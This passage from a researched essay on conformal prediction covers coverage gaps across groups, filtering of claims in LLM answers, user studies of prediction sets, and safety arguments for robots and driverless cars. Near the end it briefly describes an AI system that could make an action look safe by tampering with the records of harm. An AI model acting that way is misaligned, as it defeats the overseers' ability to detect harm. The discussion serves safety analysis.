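| Heating needs of buildings | Roofs of 200 square meters or less | Nowhere |
| Insurance charges | Nowhere | Smokers |
| Strength of concrete | Nowhere | Concrete over 50 days old |
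| Noise from airfoils | Nowhere | High frequencies, slightly |
| Output of a power plant | Nowhere | Nowhere |

Adaptive ranges corrected the shortfall for large houses but produced one for smokers. The choice of method therefore doesn't show in advance which groups will have low coverage, and coverage has to be checked for each group. The California data contain more than 20,000 cases, which suggests a large dataset doesn't prevent the problem. For the power plant, coverage held at both low and high outdoor temperatures, so an engineer who knew only the temperature could reasonably rely on the average coverage.

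Agarwal and colleagues tested their own method, which covered the groups using narrower ranges. Of the many conformal variants they ran, they reported those with the narrowest average ranges, which may also be the most likely to fall short of the stated coverage for some group.

In *With Malice Towards None* (2019), Romano, Barber and colleagues predicted how often 15,656 Americans used medical services, with about 6,300 people in each calibration set. At the 90 percent level, fixed-width ranges covered 92.0 percent of non-white people and 87.1 percent of white people. The model made larger errors for white people, so they would have needed wider ranges to reach 90 percent coverage.

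Romano and colleagues also tried a model that predicts the lower and upper ends of each person's range, then applied a conformal correction. Coverage was 90.5 percent for non-white people and 89.4 percent for white people, although the method did not guarantee that the two would be close. The 90 percent figure overstated coverage for white people by about three points with the first method and by less than one with the second.

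The second method achieved this without a separate threshold for each race, which could matter where the law restricts different treatment of protected groups. But the model still took race as an input. Equal coverage also wouldn't satisfy someone who believes a person is owed a decision on her own case, because each range would still depend on how other people used medical services.

### Language models and little-known subjects

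For a language model, a conformal method can remove doubtful claims from an answer instead of listing several answers. It scores each claim and deletes those below a threshold, chosen so that at least 90 percent of the filtered answers meet a standard of accuracy. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) tested this on short biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model. They counted a biography as a miss if more than three false claims remained.

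The experiment used 5,890 biographies for calibration and 2,500 for testing, and was repeated 200 times. The standard method's miss rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages had received fewer views in a month. Pages with fewer than 100 views made up only 1.5 percent of the data, so misses among them could barely affect the overall rate. A user who asks about an obscure person often knows the person is obscure, so on the second view she shouldn't take the overall level as the probability for her answer.

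Cherian and colleagues corrected the differences by letting the threshold depend on features of the request. Coverage became accurate regardless of a page's popularity, but the filter deleted more claims about little-known people.

They also tried stating a different level for each answer. For a question about how often a shingles vaccine is required, a 90 percent filter deleted nearly the whole answer, while a 63 percent filter kept almost all of it. Across a set of medical questions, the stated levels ranged from 50 to 85 percent, and among answers with similar levels, the share that were accurate matched the stated level. A user would learn more from such a number than from a fixed 90 percent, though it is still a frequency among many answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged which medical claims the reference answers supported, so its mistakes could have affected the results.

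*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) found the same pattern in biographies written by two other models. Overall coverage nearly matched targets from 50 to 90 percent, but coverage within subgroups deviated somewhat. Methods designed for multiple groups reduced this error. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warned that an average guarantee can still hold when coverage is low on hard prompts, because high coverage on easy ones makes up for it.

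When each group is calibrated separately and each group's guarantee has a small probability of failing, the probability that at least one fails grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem for models that may decline to answer. Under the beta distribution, a group with 50 calibration cases has an 11 percent chance of coverage below 85 percent. With ten such groups that don't overlap, the chance that at least one is below 85 percent is about 70 percent.

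### When the population changes

These gaps can exist while the overall guarantee holds, but when the population changes, coverage can drop for everyone. Mehrtens and colleagues showed this with tissue slides from five clinics. They trained a tumor classifier on slides from three of the clinics and calibrated it on 1,000 images. Coverage met the stated level on new images from those three clinics but fell short on images from the other two. After they recalibrated with 1,000 images from the other two clinics, coverage returned to the stated level.

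Coverage also fell when they changed only the mix of diagnoses. Suppose a skin clinic's system covers 95 percent of moles and 80 percent of other lesions. If two-thirds of its cases are moles, overall coverage is

2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 80% = 90%.

At a specialist clinic where only a third of the cases are moles, average coverage would be 85 percent, even if the system worked as well on each kind of lesion as it does elsewhere. Differences in coverage between kinds of lesion would then lower the clinic's average, even if the clinic had never noticed them.

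A hospital that finds 80 percent coverage in one group should therefore check its overall coverage. If overall coverage is still 90 percent, the hospital may need a different score or a separate threshold for the group. If it has fallen too, the patients or equipment may have changed, and the hospital may need to recalibrate for everyone. Recalibration restores overall coverage but does not by itself make coverage equal across groups.

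### Departures that group figures miss

None of these studies measured pointwise coverage on real data, since most detailed records occur only once. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) proposes an indirect test, which trains a classifier to predict from a person's features whether her set will contain the truth. If the classifier predicts this better on new cases than a constant 90 percent does, pointwise coverage can't be 90 percent for everyone.

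One version of the test estimates the average distance between pointwise coverage and the stated level. Groups can only give a lower bound on this distance, as the clinic with 1,000 patients shows. Coverage is 96 percent in one age group and 84 percent in the other, so the average distance from 90 percent is 6 points. Grouping patients by presentation instead gives 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. Using both features gives 9.6 points if the system covered none of the 20 young patients with a rare presentation, and 8.4 if it covered all of them. If we treat these counts as exact rates, dividing the groups further could raise the average distance but never lower it.

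The bound can be far too low if the groups have little to do with the errors. Braun and colleagues simulated cases with eight features, only one of which affected how much the outcome varied. Pointwise coverage differed from 90 percent by 9.8 points on average. With 1,500 test cases, their classifier estimated 9.1 points, whereas a standard measure based on groups of similar cases gave 1.6. The same measure gave 1.4 for prediction sets with perfect pointwise coverage, so its value was nearly the same in both situations.

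This result supports continuing to search for groups with detectable errors in coverage, instead of checking only age, sex and race. It also limits the conclusions one can draw from the skin lesion and power plant examples, where the average looked like a good guide for the groups that researchers had chosen. Even if a classifier finds no such errors, pointwise coverage may still be uneven, because a better classifier might find some.

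Braun and colleagues suggest that the classifier's estimate could also replace the stated level for an individual case. The clinic could give the 34-year-old woman such an estimate instead of 90 percent, but it would depend heavily on how the classifier combined her age and presentation.

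## What readers take the number to mean and whether it helps them decide

A doctor who uses a conformal system usually sees a list of diagnoses and one coverage level, with no separate estimate for her patient. Several published papers treat that level as a probability for one person. Experiments have tested whether people make better decisions with prediction sets, regardless of how they interpret the level.

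### Misreadings in print

In *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (*Nature Medicine*, 2023), Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues argued that AI tools with good average accuracy can't give reliable advice to every patient. Average accuracy doesn't answer a patient who asks "Are you sure?" They recommended conformal prediction, which they said converts a rough notion of uncertainty into "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". In their example, a patient with a headache receives a shortlist of possible causes. They wrote that, under some general assumptions, the shortlist is guaranteed to contain her true diagnosis with a confidence level her doctor can choose, such as 95 percent.

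This description is partly right, because the shortlist depends on the patient's own symptoms and a long one is a sign that the model's prediction for her is uncertain. But the 95 percent is an average over patients, so it has the same weakness that Banerji and colleagues criticised in other tools. They cite four sources for personalised measures of uncertainty, and one of these, Vovk's 2012 paper, contains the proof that pointwise coverage cannot be guaranteed.

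In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Hullman (2024) used this commentary to illustrate the first of four misconceptions she had seen in medical papers. She explained that people assume a set built from a patient's details must have the stated coverage among patients with those details. A reader suggested that a set expresses uncertainty about an individual without quantifying it, as when a system can't place someone in one of two groups at the 90 percent level. Hullman thought this was fine to say, as long as nobody took it to give the true probability for that person.

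Other medical papers make similar statements. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* correctly describes the guarantee as marginal, then adds that the method gives each individual an uncertainty bound useful for personalised healthcare. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, a study of multiple sclerosis, supports its method's validity with a plot of error rates over the whole test set.

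*Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung cancer paper, presents conformal prediction as a way to convey how much confidence a prediction deserves for the individual patient. Its practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. It recommends that doctors respond to an ambiguous prediction set by monitoring the patient more closely or ordering more tests, and that they not change her treatment because of the ambiguity alone.

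Specialists in the method also use this language. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) describe a patient named John Smith whose 95 percent prediction set contains diseases B and D, which they write "means that the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". On the view that the level applies when no relevant fact is left out, this would be right only if the doctor had no reason to think that Smith's symptoms or the number of diseases in his set affected coverage. Later, they define the level more carefully as how often the sets are correct.

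Hullman also described the opposite error. Some sceptical papers call conformal prediction unreliable for subsets of the data, as if it could provide only marginal coverage. They do not account for methods that guarantee coverage for named groups, such as setting a separate threshold for each group. A hospital that believed these papers might never ask for group coverage that its supplier could provide.

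Nobody appears to have published an experiment on what people take a coverage level to mean. The nearest evidence concerns confidence intervals. Hullman and colleagues cite Belia and colleagues (2005) and Hoekstra and colleagues (2014), who showed that even researchers have difficulty interpreting a 95 percent confidence level. A common mistake is to apply the level to one particular interval, and Hullman and colleagues see the same mistake in descriptions of conformal sets. Doctors and patients probably make it too, though nobody seems to have measured how often.

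### What people do with prediction sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) preregistered their main comparisons and ran a randomised trial with 450 members of the public. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in Reddit comments, or what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The conformal sets had about the same coverage as the three-answer sets, but their size varied with the model's uncertainty.

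People who saw conformal sets were more accurate than both other groups in all three tasks. The table gives their advantage over people who saw three answers, in standard deviations of participants' accuracy.

| Task | Stated coverage | Average size of conformal sets | Advantage over three-answer sets | Answers chosen from the conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 95% |
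| Emotions | 92% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 99% |

In the emotion task, people given conformal sets were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those given three answers. The conformal sets contained the right answer 92 percent of the time, so people often chose a wrong answer when the right one was in the set. The model's own first choice was right 67 percent of the time, but participants couldn't see which answer that was. In the photograph task, the sets tended to lower people's accuracy on objects that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries.

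As the last column shows, participants chose answers from the set about as often as the set contained the correct answer, but this doesn't necessarily mean they understood the coverage level. They saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could have learned from experience how far to trust the sets. The screen also presented coverage as a probability for the single case. In the emotion task, it displayed "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the list. Someone who believed this and knew nothing else would normally choose from the list every time, not 92 percent of the time.

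Hullman's group found a less consistent benefit in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Four of the images were ordinary and 12 had distortions such as blur or frost. Participants saw no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set with a 95 percent coverage level. Both the top answer and the top ten came with the model's confidence scores.

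On easy images, the sets were no better than the other predictions and sometimes worse. On easy distorted images, for example, people with sets were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for people who saw only the top answer. The sets were most useful for some of the hard distorted images:

| What people saw | Accuracy when sets averaged 30 labels | Accuracy when sets averaged 91 labels |
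|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 24% | 52% |
| Top answer | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten answers | 36% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 45% | 51% |

For the images in the last column, people with sets did about as well as people with no help. The sets contained the right label for 90 percent of the hard distorted images, while the top ten answers contained it for 60 percent of those in the middle column and 20 percent of those in the last. People with sets may therefore have done better than people with ten answers simply because the right label was on their list more often. The right label was also easy to overlook. When people with sets mislabelled an ordinary image, it was in the set 60 percent of the time.

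In a post about the study, Hullman wrote that ideally her group would have tested sets whose stated coverage was false. That would have required picking images very selectively, because coverage stayed above 80 percent even for distorted images. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people behave when the stated coverage is 90 percent but the sets cover only 70 percent of cases like theirs.

Doctors are hard to recruit for studies of medical decisions, but Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, recruited 62 cardiologists to interpret recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They compared a system that offered one interpretation with a system that offered several, and simulated the AI in both, a design known as a Wizard-of-Oz study. Cardiologists who received several interpretations were more accurate, by 0.53 standard deviations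 in complex cases and by 0.67 among those with less than ten years' experience. This is good evidence that offering several interpretations can help doctors, but the study did not compare different ways of understanding a coverage level.

A doctor might also mistake a prediction set for the list a colleague would have drawn up. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels experts had given the same images of cervical cells, and the two matched exactly in only about a third of cases.

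### Equal coverage and unequal help

Equalising coverage across groups might make a coverage level safer to quote. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also makes prediction sets equally helpful. They recruited 600 people to identify occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. For each of the three tasks, 50 people had no help and 50 saw each of three kinds of set. One kind used the same threshold for all groups and another used a separate threshold for each group, both with a target of 90 percent coverage. The groups were defined by the age or gender of the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings.

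For each group, the researchers estimated how much the sets multiplied the odds of a correct answer, compared with no help. They then divided the largest multiplier by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means the sets helped with every group equally.

| Task | Groups | Ratio with a common threshold | Ratio with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations in photographs | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupations in biographies | Gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
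| Emotions in recordings | Gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Separate thresholds made the help less equal in all three tasks. They raised the odds of a correct answer by 37 percent for photographs of people who looked under 25. They lowered the odds by 9 percent for photographs of people who looked over 65, although the decrease could be due to chance.

Longer lists are the likely reason. To raise coverage for a group that is difficult for the model, a system has to add answers to that group's lists, and people do worse with longer lists. In the photograph task, separate thresholds reduced the largest difference in coverage between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 points, but increased the largest difference in average list length from 0.75 to 3.16 answers.

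Whether higher coverage helps depends on how well the reader can pick the right answer from a list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme readers: an expert who is right whenever the list contains the truth, and someone who picks from the list at random. Suppose the clinic raises coverage for rare presentations from 70 to 90 percent by lengthening each list from two diagnoses to four. The expert's accuracy on these patients would rise from 70 to 90 percent, while the random guesser's would fall from 35 to 22.5 percent.

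Cresswell and colleagues recommend making set sizes similar across groups instead of equalising coverage. This suits tasks like theirs, where people must choose one answer and every mistake counts the same. It is riskier in the clinic, because shorter lists for patients with rare presentations would omit more diseases, and missing a melanoma does far more harm than having to read a longer list.

### A helpful list and a reader who understands it

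A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know whether the system improves its doctors' diagnoses on average. A trial can measure this even if no doctor understands the coverage level. Hullman suggested that a statement of uncertainty with a misleading guarantee can still be useful if it leads people to think more broadly. This suggestion partly answers Recht's complaint about such guarantees.

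Understanding the level matters when the doctor decides whether to look beyond the list. Suppose the clinic can afford second opinions for 200 of its 1,000 patients, and a second opinion finds the right diagnosis in half the cases where the list omits it. If the clinic chooses the 200 at random, about 20 of their lists will be wrong, and second opinions will correct about 10. If it chooses the 200 patients with rare presentations, 60 lists will be wrong, and second opinions will correct about 30. A doctor who believes that every list has a 90 percent chance of being right has no reason to prefer the second plan.

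A clinic can therefore treat the coverage level as describing only the procedure, if it also has rules for when to look further. Doctors would use each list as a prompt, and the clinic would base its rules on group records, without giving any individual patient a probability. The display should then describe the procedure too. In the emotion task, participants saw a probability that the particular list was right, so the results don't show whether people would do as well with a message such as "lists like this are right 92 times in 100".

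The patient may still find this unsatisfying. A commenter on Hullman's post, who works with health insurance claims, pointed out that one patient can't tell from a high detection rate across a population whether an invasive test makes sense for her.

### Three ways to tell the patient

The clinic's doctor could describe the same record to the 34-year-old woman in three ways:

| Wording | What it asserts | Is it true? |
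|---|---|---|
| "I am 90 percent certain that your list is right." | A probability for her, given what the doctor knows | The records don't support it |
| "These lists were right for 900 in 1,000 patients here." | A count of past patients | Yes |
| "These lists were right for 900 in 1,000 patients here, but for only 140 of the 200 with a rare presentation like yours." | The same count, and a count for one of her groups | Yes |

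The first wording matches the coverage among similar patients if the system covered 18 of the 20 young patients with rare presentations, but the doctor has no evidence that it did. 90 percent is a poor figure for any patient whose presentation she knows, since coverage was 70 percent for rare presentations and 95 percent for the others.

The second wording is true, but the clinic had to go back and count to be able to use it, because the conformal guarantee alone would not have given it this number. But a patient who asks about her own list and hears this count will naturally assume it is the most relevant one the doctor has, so the doctor would mislead her by leaving out the figure for rare presentations.

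The third wording corrects this omission and gives the number of cases, so the patient can see that the lower figure is based on 200 people, not a handful. But it is also selective, because the doctor could have said just as truthfully that the lists were right for 480 of the 500 patients under 40, which would have sounded reassuring. She should give both figures and add that the clinic has seen only 20 patients who belong to both groups. If the clinic has counted how many of their lists were right, she can give that count too, with a warning that it could easily have been different by chance.

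This is a lot to explain in a short appointment. If she has time for only one group figure, the one for rare presentations is better, because it is a reason to consider a biopsy and a missed melanoma would harm the patient much more than an unnecessary test.

### What to ask before relying on a set

A doctor, lender or judge can find out whether a coverage level is a reasonable guide to one case without understanding the proof behind it. Four questions cover most of what matters. A supplier should be able to answer the first three, partly because some laws already require suppliers to state performance.

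1. **Which population did the calibration cases come from?** Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a lender that builds a model on card holders who are mostly older men, then applies it to younger applicants, more of whom are women. The system may not give any warning of such a change. Two more of the misconceptions on Hullman's list are that the conformal score detects unfamiliar cases and that a method can keep its coverage in a new population without further assumptions. Coverage can survive a change, as it did through the Covid pandemic for the commenter who works with insurance claims, but someone has to check.

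2. **For which groups has anyone counted the misses?** The answer should include the number of cases in each group and the coverage for lists of different lengths. Mehrtens and colleagues criticise studies that keep only the sets with one answer and treat them as especially reliable, because conformal prediction guarantees nothing about those sets in particular. In their own test, single-answer sets were right more often than promised, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, coverage on ordinary images was close to 95 percent for short and long lists alike. In the clinic, by contrast, lists with one diagnosis were right only 87 percent of the time.

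3. **How many calibration cases were there, and from how many people?** Kladny and colleagues worry that a guarantee which holds for any number of cases may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few. Repeated measurements can also make a calibration set look larger than it is. The multiple sclerosis study calibrated its model on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients, or about eight visits each. At a 90 percent level, coverage would typically vary by about 0.4 points between calibration sets of 5,771 unrelated cases. If all of a patient's visits were alike, it would vary by about 1.1 points.

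4. **What is known about this person that the system did not use?** The woman of 34 has a family history of autoimmune disease and takes two medicines. If the system ignored these facts, her doctor has to take them into account herself, and a prediction set makes this difficult because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how credible each answer is. Suppose a well-calibrated model gave disease B a probability of 75 percent and disease D 20 percent, and a family history tripled the odds of D relative to B. The doctor could work out that the two were now almost equally likely, at 75 to 60. From a list that contains only the names B and D, she can't tell whether the family history should change her mind.

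## What a safety argument may conclude when one failure is enough

A robot or a driverless car may act on its own predictions within a second, before anyone can question them as a doctor can question a list of diagnoses, and one mistake can be fatal. Its developer needs a safety argument, which is a reasoned case, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. Ideally the argument would show that the next action won't cause a disaster, but a coverage level shows only that few prediction sets will miss the true answer across cases drawn from a stated population.

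### A thousand uses

Suppose a system has a miss rate of 0.1 percent and its misses are independent of one another. The probability that it gets through 1,000 uses without a miss is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At least one miss is therefore more likely than not. For a 95 percent chance of no misses, the developer would need a miss rate of about 0.005 percent. Split conformal prediction would then need about 19,500 calibration cases before it could exclude any answer.

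The ranking argument leads to a similar number. Suppose the developer uses the largest of n calibration scores as the threshold. The next m prediction sets all contain the truth if the largest of the n + m scores belongs to a calibration case, which has probability n/(n + m) for exchangeable cases without ties. For a 95 percent chance that all of the next 1,000 sets contain the truth, the developer needs 19,000 calibration cases, or 19 for every future use. A system that people will use a million times needs 19 million.

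Higher coverage also makes decisions more cautious. For one class of planning problems, Zhao and colleagues show that a small increase in coverage adds more caution, other things equal, where the scores are sparse. Scores are usually sparsest at the extreme, so the last fraction of a percent of coverage tends to add the most.

Not every miss causes serious harm. If only one in 20 does, a miss rate of 0.1 percent gives a harm rate of 0.005 percent, which is low enough for 1,000 uses. But the conformal guarantee doesn't give the share of misses that cause harm, so the developer has to find it separately. That share could be high, as in the biopsy example, where every miss was a melanoma.

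Misses may also not be independent. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that every car in a driverless fleet runs the same software. A faulty update, a power cut that darkens traffic signals or an overloaded phone network could affect hundreds of cars at once. If 1,000 cars each make one trip a day with a miss rate of 0.1 percent, and the misses are independent, the operator should expect about one miss a day. If misses occur only when something disables the whole fleet, the same rate means 1,000 misses on one day in every 1,000 and none on the others. An emergency service would have to prepare very differently for these two fleets.

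### Certain failure in one situation

A system can miss for everyone in a small enough group and still meet its coverage level, as with the patients under 25 in the blood pressure example. At 99.9 percent coverage, a situation that makes up 0.1 percent of use is rare enough. Out of 100,000 trips, the system could miss on all 100 that involve the situation and on none of the other 99,900. That gap is far larger than most of the group gaps researchers have measured.

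Collecting more calibration cases of every kind doesn't solve the problem. Among 20,000 cases, about 20 would involve the situation. If these have the highest scores, the threshold for 99.9 percent coverage is the 20th highest score, so most such cases still score above it and aren't covered.

If a situation arises once in 1,000 cases, a tester who examines 1,000 random cases has a 37 percent chance of never encountering it. To guarantee 99.9 percent coverage within that situation, the developer would need 999 calibration cases of that kind, which would mean collecting about a million random cases. Staging the situation would take much less work, but someone would have to think of it first.

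A recall of driverless taxis shows how specific such a situation can be. It concerned driving behavior rather than prediction sets, but the difficulty is the same. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes taxis that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and sometimes drove on before the lights went off. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users, and the software began to classify some waiting taxis as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle.

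The faulty software was on 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so nobody could have found the problem by counting crashes. Its engineers found the fault while investigating a rise in cars passing stopped school buses.

### Adversaries, new conditions and sequences of actions

The coverage guarantee assumes exchangeable cases, so it doesn't apply to inputs that someone has chosen because they cause misses. Suppose an attacker has a copy of a system with 99.9 percent coverage. He would need to try about 1,000 random inputs, on average, to find one that causes a miss. He could then submit that input repeatedly, and coverage for his inputs would be zero.

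The same can happen without an attacker. A planning program that searches thousands of possible actions for the best predicted result will tend to find actions whose risks it underestimates. The doctor who always chose the drug with the better-looking range had a small version of this problem.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to conditions that were absent when the developer calibrated the system. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) surveys methods that keep adjusting as new data arrive. One recalibrates on a sliding window of recent cases, and its coverage is approximately right if the errors meet certain conditions. Another makes no assumption about the distribution of the data, but it reaches approximately the stated coverage only in the long run. A long-run guarantee allows any finite number of early misses, so it is of little use when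 the first miss could be fatal.

If a robot takes ten steps and has 99 percent coverage at each, the probability that all ten prediction sets are right is about 90 percent when the misses are independent, and at least 90 percent when they aren't. Steps that would each be acceptable alone can also cause harm together, such as giving a patient two drugs that are dangerous in combination. A developer who wants a guarantee about the whole sequence has to calibrate on whole sequences, treating each one as a single case.

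### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that provides a guarantee of this kind for robots that use a language model to plan. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works in four steps.

1. The language model proposes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
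2. The model gives each of the five options a probability of being correct.
3. The system applies a conformal threshold, which leaves a prediction set of one or more options.
4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the options to a person, who chooses one or stops the robot if none is right.

For tasks with several steps, the score for a calibration task depends on the step where the model gave the correct action its lowest probability. If these probabilities were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 in a three-step task, the score would be based on 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, all three prediction sets contain the correct action. With a threshold of 0.5, the second set leaves it out, and the whole task counts as a miss. The guarantee therefore applies to complete tasks, so coverage isn't lost from one step to the next.

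Ren and colleagues also allowed for the chance that their 400 calibration scenarios were unrepresentative. They adjusted the threshold so that, with 99 percent probability, the long-run success rate would be at least the target. A target of 85 percent requires calibrating at about 89 percent, as calculated from the beta distribution.

KnowNo was tested on real robots in two settings. In one, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. In the other, a mobile robot moved or threw away objects in an office kitchen.

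| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Tasks with a correct plan | 76% | 87% |
| Tasks completed | 74% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the robot asked for help | 92% | 67% |
| Tasks completed by a robot that never asked | 38% | 51% |

The plans met both targets, and asking for help greatly increased the number of completed tasks. In the kitchen, however, the robot completed only 76 percent of tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans and that the text given to the language model describes the surroundings correctly.

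The 85 percent is an average over scenarios, each of which combines an environment, an instruction and a goal. If instructions about ambiguous bowls make up at most 15 percent of the scenarios, the robot could put the metal bowl in the microwave every time, without asking, and still meet the target. The guarantee also requires new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, so a guarantee for one office kitchen may not hold in a family's home.

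The most dangerous misses are prediction sets whose only option is wrong, because nobody gets a chance to stop the robot. In the kitchen, the robot acted without help in 33 percent of tasks and had a wrong plan in 13 percent. If all the wrong plans occurred when it acted alone, 39 percent of its unassisted plans were wrong. The real figure may be much lower, but it matters more to a safety argument than the overall success rate.

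Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a wrong answer. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

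A safety argument that relies on the guarantee therefore has to allow for reviewers' errors. If the kitchen robot asks for help in 67 percent of tasks and people answer wrongly 5 percent of the time, up to 3.4 percent of all tasks will have a wrong plan because of those answers alone. Ren and colleagues suggested that later versions could account for human errors and errors in what the robot sees and does.

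*LBAP* (2024) adds a check of whether an action is feasible, so that the planner's confidence matches its chance of success more closely. A better confidence score can spare people unnecessary questions, but it doesn't change what a conformal guarantee averages over, since KnowNo reached its target even with GPT-3.5, an old language model biased towards options D and E. With that model, KnowNo asked for help more often, in 86 percent of tasks.

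### A bound on harm for each action

A developer could instead try to limit the probability of harm from each action in the situation where the system proposes it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive such a limit in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people who each have a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data, and one of them is true, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may approve a harmful action against the advice of the member who is right. If it adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, its figure can't be lower than the true probability.

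Real theories differ in how well they fit the data, so the method drops the least plausible ones. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data. It then keeps each theory that has at least a share c of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The limit is the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts. Suppose there are three theories:

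| Theory | Probability given the data | Share of the combined probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Second | 8% | 8.2% | 1% |
| Third | 2% | 2% | 40% |

Averaging over the theories gives a probability of harm of about 1 percent. If c is 5 percent, the method drops the third theory and the limit is also 1 percent. If c is 1 percent, the method keeps the third theory and the limit is 40 percent. A system that rejects any action with a limit above 5 percent would therefore allow the action when c is 5 percent and reject it when c is 1 percent.

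Bengio and colleagues prove that if c is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the limit holds for every action at every time. Because the limit holds for all actions at once, rather than on average, it applies even to an action that someone chose in order to cause harm, as long as the system calculates the limit exactly.

This is a much stronger statement about one action than a coverage level can provide, and it needs much stronger assumptions. The true theory has to be on the list from the start, with a probability above zero. If the list is long, c also has to be very small. The experiment had 1,024 equally probable candidate theories, so 95 percent certainty would require c below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.005 percent. The method would then have to keep theories that the data had almost ruled out.

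The experiment was a game of up to 25 moves with ten possible actions, in which too high a reward caused an explosion. When c was very small, the system rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When c was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. Bengio and colleagues also tried a filter that knew the true probability of harm, but it still allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10 percent per move, because 25 moves at that risk give a 93 percent chance of an explosion. A limit of 0.2 percent per move would keep the total risk below 5 percent.

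The certainty of 1 − δ is also a frequency, taken over the data sequences the system might have received, so Neyman could have said that it too describes a procedure. But one unlucky sequence can make the limits wrong for many actions, whereas conformal misses may be scattered across cases.

A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when someone records it make the same predictions while the records are accurate. A system that relied on the theory about records could make an action look safe by interfering with them. With a small enough c, the system keeps both theories until the records first fail, so it could avoid interfering if the true theory counts interference as harm.

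Nobody yet knows how to calculate these limits for a powerful AI system. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate them with neural networks, and they warn that the system proposing the actions might learn to exploit errors in the approximation. They also leave open how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something a program can predict, and how to keep the method from rejecting too many harmless actions.

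### Average safety and concentrated risk on the road

People who work on driverless cars have argued for years about whether a good average safety record is enough. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, hold that the cars should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, but that this alone doesn't make them acceptable. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but every person it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus.

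They object that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. They cite a European Commission report which recommends that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if the total falls. They also object that the law judges a driver on what he did in the case at hand, so having saved 1,000 lives would not excuse one homicide.

They also show that the average depends on the choice of reference class. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A new driverless car on dry city streets will look safe compared with an average driver who drives a 12-year-old car, sometimes in snow. An apparent safety benefit of automation may also come from the car's other equipment. Koopman and Widen describe data in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 percent more crashes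 with it on than off. These users' cars still appeared much safer than the average car, which lacked comparable safety equipment.

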